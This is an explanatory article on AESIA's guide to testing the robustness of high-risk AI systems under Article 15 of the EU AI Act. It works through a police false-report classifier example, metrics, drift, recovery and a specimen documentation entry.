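The robustness guide dates from 10 December 2025, and AESIA planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus on AI. No newer version seems to have appeared, although *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (November 2026), a guide for public authorities from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, already mentions the new law. The robustness guide's advice on testing is still usable because the wording of Article 15 did not change.

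### The six steps

AESIA recommends that providers assess robustness in six steps:

1. Set objectives for robustness and choose metrics for them.
2. Plan experiments, using statistical, formal or empirical methods or a combination.
3. Run the experiments and record the data, outputs and results.
4. Compare the results with the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret the results together, including how they have changed over time.
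6. Decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, go back to the step that needs work and repeat.

In the guide's example of a system that recommends employees for promotion, the design team chooses four properties (reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance) and sets a threshold for each. The team creates separate test data for each property and keeps it out of training. It also stores every result with the model version that produced it, so an auditor could later check whether the results belong to the model on the market.

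A provider could abuse the sixth step by changing the test until the system passed. If a system fails, the guide suggests adding objectives or metrics, rethinking the experiments, changing how the provider collects data, or correcting the analysis. It also mentions "other measures", which presumably include improving the model.

An inadequate system can pass by luck if it is tested enough times. With a 10% chance of passing each round, it has a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven rounds (1 − 0.9⁷). A provider can guard against this by setting the pass threshold in advance, recording failed rounds and keeping one set of test data unused until the final decision.

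### Testing a system that detects false police reports

Another of AESIA's examples is a system that helps police recognise false reports, for instance of a theft that never happened. In its risk analysis, the provider warns that a few keywords could make the system misclassify a report. The worst error is to label a genuine report false, because the police might then not follow it up properly.

To test for this, the provider selects equal numbers of genuine and false reports. It then uses a broad list of Spanish words to create new versions of each report, with 5% of the words changed at random. Finally, it compares the system's output for the new versions with its output for the originals.

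The guide doesn't specify how many reports to use or how many may change category. Suppose the provider selects 200 genuine and 200 false reports of 300 words each and makes ten versions of each report, changing 15 words in every version. This produces 4,000 versions. The system changes its answer from "genuine" to "false" for 8% of the versions of genuine reports, and from "false" to "genuine" for 2% of the versions of false ones.

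The average is 5% only because the test contains equal numbers of both. If 95% of the reports that police receive are genuine, the same rates give an average of 7.7%, and nearly all of these changes are the more serious error. The provider should therefore report the two rates separately.

A pass would show that random changes to a few words rarely alter the system's answer, but not that the answer is correct. The test is also poor at finding the problem that prompted it. Suppose the system bases its answer on a single word in each report. Random changes to 5% of the words affect that word in only about 5% of the versions, so the system would keep its answer in the other 95% and could pass if the provider tolerated a 5% change rate. Replacing each word in turn and looking for the largest effect would be a better test. For 400 reports of 300 words each, this takes 120,000 runs, which is feasible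 for a small classifier.

Random changes can also produce nonsense or alter the meaning. Reports with typical typing mistakes, or with the same events described in another officer's words, would be closer to what the system will receive in use. For testing deliberate attempts to fool a language model, the guide mentions TextAttack, an open-source tool that searches for wordings that change the model's answer.

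If none of the 200 genuine reports changes category in any of its ten versions, the provider can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of genuine reports would change category in the same test. The provider cannot claim a lower percentage by counting all 2,000 versions, because the ten versions of each report are not independent.

The provider chooses the threshold. AESIA recommends consulting people with different backgrounds before development starts, which could give the police and victims' groups some influence over the choice. An authority could still find the threshold too lenient under Article 15(1).

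The guide adds a second check, which it calls an incomplete formal method. The provider builds a function from word frequencies that gives the correct result for every report in a control group, then compares the AI system's predictions with this function both inside and outside the group. This does not prove robustness. A function fitted to one group of reports may do badly on others, so a disagreement would not show which of the two is wrong. If both rely on the same keywords, they may also agree only because of those keywords.

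### The metrics annex

Most of the metrics in the guide's annex, such as F1 score and AUC, are ordinary performance measures. They show robustness only when the provider compares them with and without a disturbance. The guide is not always clear about this, and treats a lower Hamming loss (the share of labels a system gets wrong when each item can have several) as a sign of greater robustness. A system can have a low Hamming loss on clean data and still fail when the input contains a typing mistake.

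The annex also leaves the provider to choose between metrics that can give very different impressions. Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gets 99 of 100 doses exactly right and gives 5 units too many in the other. The root mean squared error, which averages the squared errors and then takes the square root, is only 0.5 units. The maximum error is 5 units, which could be dangerous. The annex includes both metrics, but the maximum error matters more for a pump.

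Its advice on disturbances is more useful. To test a camera system against water on the lens with a formal method, the provider needs a function that describes the effect at adjustable strength. The provider can also use this function in ordinary tests, increasing the strength in small steps to find the point at which performance falls below the limit. This is more informative than a pass at one arbitrary strength.

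### Who does what

The guide divides the work between the provider and the deployer, in this example the police:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Sets and documents minimum values for the metrics | Trains staff and follows the installation instructions |
| During use | Supplies dashboards, alerts and a way to report errors | Watches the metrics and reports errors |
| After a failure | Corrects the system, or updates the documents and informs deployers if it cannot keep its guarantees | Uses the backup and fail-safe plans |

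If nobody responds to an alert within a time "established as safe", the system should shut down automatically. AESIA doesn't suggest how long that should be. The police could probably work without the software for days, but switching off a grid controller without a replacement could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

An alert about falling accuracy also requires someone to know the correct answers, which may take months to emerge in a police investigation. The guide mentions tools that estimate accuracy from the system's confidence. If a system is 90% confident in each of 100 decisions, about 90 should be correct. But this only works if the system's confidence matches its performance, and distribution shift can cause the two to differ. Checking a random sample of decisions by hand is slower but more reliable.

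### Backups and recovery

AESIA expects the provider to supply automatic backups of data and models, components that fail safely, and tools for restoring the system after a failure. In the police example, the system runs in several data centres so that a failure at one site does not interrupt the service. Before a new version goes live, a tool tests it and checks its accuracy.

Running the system in several places keeps it available but does not make its answers more reliable, because two copies of the same model will make the same mistake on the same report. To protect against wrong answers, the provider needs a backup that works differently, such as a set of simple rules or a person.

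The guide's promotion example includes a fallback for missing data. The system alerts staff when it has less information than average about an employee, and produces an alternative ranking using estimates of the missing data. A fixed list of required fields would be a better trigger for these alerts than the average. Unless everyone has equally complete records, some employees will always fall below the average. And if a failed import deleted the same field for everyone, the average would fall too, so the system would not flag the loss.

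The tools for restoring data, models and the system concern recovery, as does the action plan for failures that the guide calls for. However, the guide's only measure of recovery is the number of incorrect data restores. A provider that restored ten backups without an error would get a perfect score even if each restore took three days. The guide has no measure of how long a failure goes unnoticed, how long the repair takes or how much of the lost performance returns.

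### Systems that keep learning

AESIA applies its advice on continued learning to systems that the provider retrains from time to time, as well as those that learn automatically in use. It distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when police start to receive reports of a new kind of online fraud. In model drift, the same input calls for a different answer. Reports of phone thefts at one railway station may have been mostly false until a gang started working there. (The guide also lists a third problem, a model too simple for its data, but that is a flaw from the start rather than a form of drift.)

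Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, and therefore a form of recovery, but it can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Backward transfer is one metric for this; it measures how new learning affects performance on earlier tasks. If a system recognised 90% of invented thefts before it learned about online fraud and 82% afterwards, its backward transfer is −8 percentage points. The guide recommends this metric, but its glossary swaps the definitions of backward and forward transfer.

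In the police example, officers correct the system's mistakes, and the provider adds anonymised copies of those reports to the training data for later versions. This could create the kind of feedback loop that Article 15(4) addresses, because the police may never discover that a report they did not follow up was genuine. The police could reduce this problem by fully investigating a random sample of the reports that the system labels false.

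### A checklist of seven methods

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, the December 2025 paper that matches the Act's requirements with technical checks, lists seven methods for robustness and safety. They mostly come from an auditors' manual and research papers. Only some of them help with recovery:

| Method | What an assessor checks | Use for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Has the system faced extreme loads or unusual cases? | Little |
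| Drift detection | Does someone monitor changes in the data and test their effects? | Helps to notice a problem |
| Chaos engineering | Has someone introduced controlled faults under realistic conditions? | Can test the whole process |
| Fail-over architecture | Are there spare components? | Keeps the service running |
| Red teaming | Has someone attacked the system to find weaknesses? | Little |
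| Human fallback | Can a person take over after a failure? | Limits harm during the repair |
| Model calibration | Does the model's confidence match its performance? | Helps to notice a problem |

This list is easier to use than AESIA's long guide, but it has no thresholds either. Most of its checks concern whether a test took place or a safeguard exists. A provider could do terribly in a stress test and still answer "yes" to the first question.

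Of the seven, chaos engineering best fills the gap in the guide. The police system's provider could set up a realistic copy of the system and damage one of the copy's data sources at 10:00 without warning the staff on duty. If the alarm goes off at 10:20, officers take over at 10:30 and the system is back to normal at 12:00, the provider has measured a detection time of 20 minutes and a recovery time of two hours. The provider should repeat the exercise with other faults and report the longest time as well as the average.

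### Aviation and medical devices

Aircraft are outside the direct scope of Article 15, but aviation guidance is useful for other providers. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the EU's aviation safety agency says it wants evidence that an AI system works safely within a declared operational domain, including in abnormal and unusual conditions (EASA, 2026). It also wants developers to have a way to detect drift and declining performance after release.

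The amount of evidence EASA wants depends on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The same reasoning could help the provider of the police system, but only if officers really check each report. EASA warns that merely putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The conference paper sets no numerical targets. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will link these specifications to existing aviation rules. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving towards requirements for specific domains.

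For conventional systems on large aeroplanes, EU certification guidance limits failures that could cause a catastrophe to about one per billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot demonstrate this, because reaching 95% confidence would take about three billion hours (340,000 years) without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the system's failure rate from those of its parts. If a component produces a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours and an independent monitor misses one in 100,000 of these, the combination meets this limit. Providers of high-risk AI systems could also set limits for the whole system, as long as they can show that the monitor is independent of the model.

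For a medical device, the limit can come from clinical practice, which gives the provider a clear pass mark without a standard for AI. In AESIA's insulin-pump example, the limit is the recommended dose range. If the glucose sensor can be wrong by 15%, the provider can test readings across that whole margin and check that none leads to a dose outside the range.

### A specimen entry

AESIA recommends documenting the minimum acceptable value of each robustness metric, the permitted range of inputs, and what happens when the system cannot meet its guarantees. The provider should update these entries after each relevant change to the model or its use.

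The entry below adds a time limit for recovery. It is an illustration and not a legal requirement, and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry for the police-report system |
|---|---|
| Disturbance | An update to the reporting form removes the accents from all Spanish text |
| Metric | Share of genuine reports that the system labels false |
| Normal level | 2% |
| Tolerated drop in performance | The error rate may rise to 3% until the repair |
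| Test | Run 2,000 stored genuine reports through the faulty form; the system may label at most 45 false |
| Alarm | Ten reports in a row without an accented letter; the alarm must go off within one hour |
| Time allowed for recovery | 24 hours from the alarm |
| Proof of recovery | The stored reports get the same labels as before the fault |
| Fallback | If the test fails or the repair takes longer than 24 hours, officers assess all reports without the system |
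| After the repair | Officers recheck every report that the system labelled false during the fault |

The alarm works without anyone knowing which reports are genuine, because a Spanish report of normal length almost always contains an accent. The test allows at most 45 errors in a random sample of 2,000, or 2.25%, so that a provider who passes can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%.

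The police can judge whether the tolerated drop is acceptable. If they receive 950 genuine reports a day, an increase of one percentage point means that the system labels about ten more of them false. Officers would find these when they rechecked the reports, but by then the victims could have lost a day or more. The police may decide that this is too long and ask for a shorter limit.

The provider should rehearse the plan with the police before release, using the faulty form on a copy of the system. If the alarm takes three hours in the rehearsal, the provider has to either make the alarm faster or change the entry to three hours and reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.
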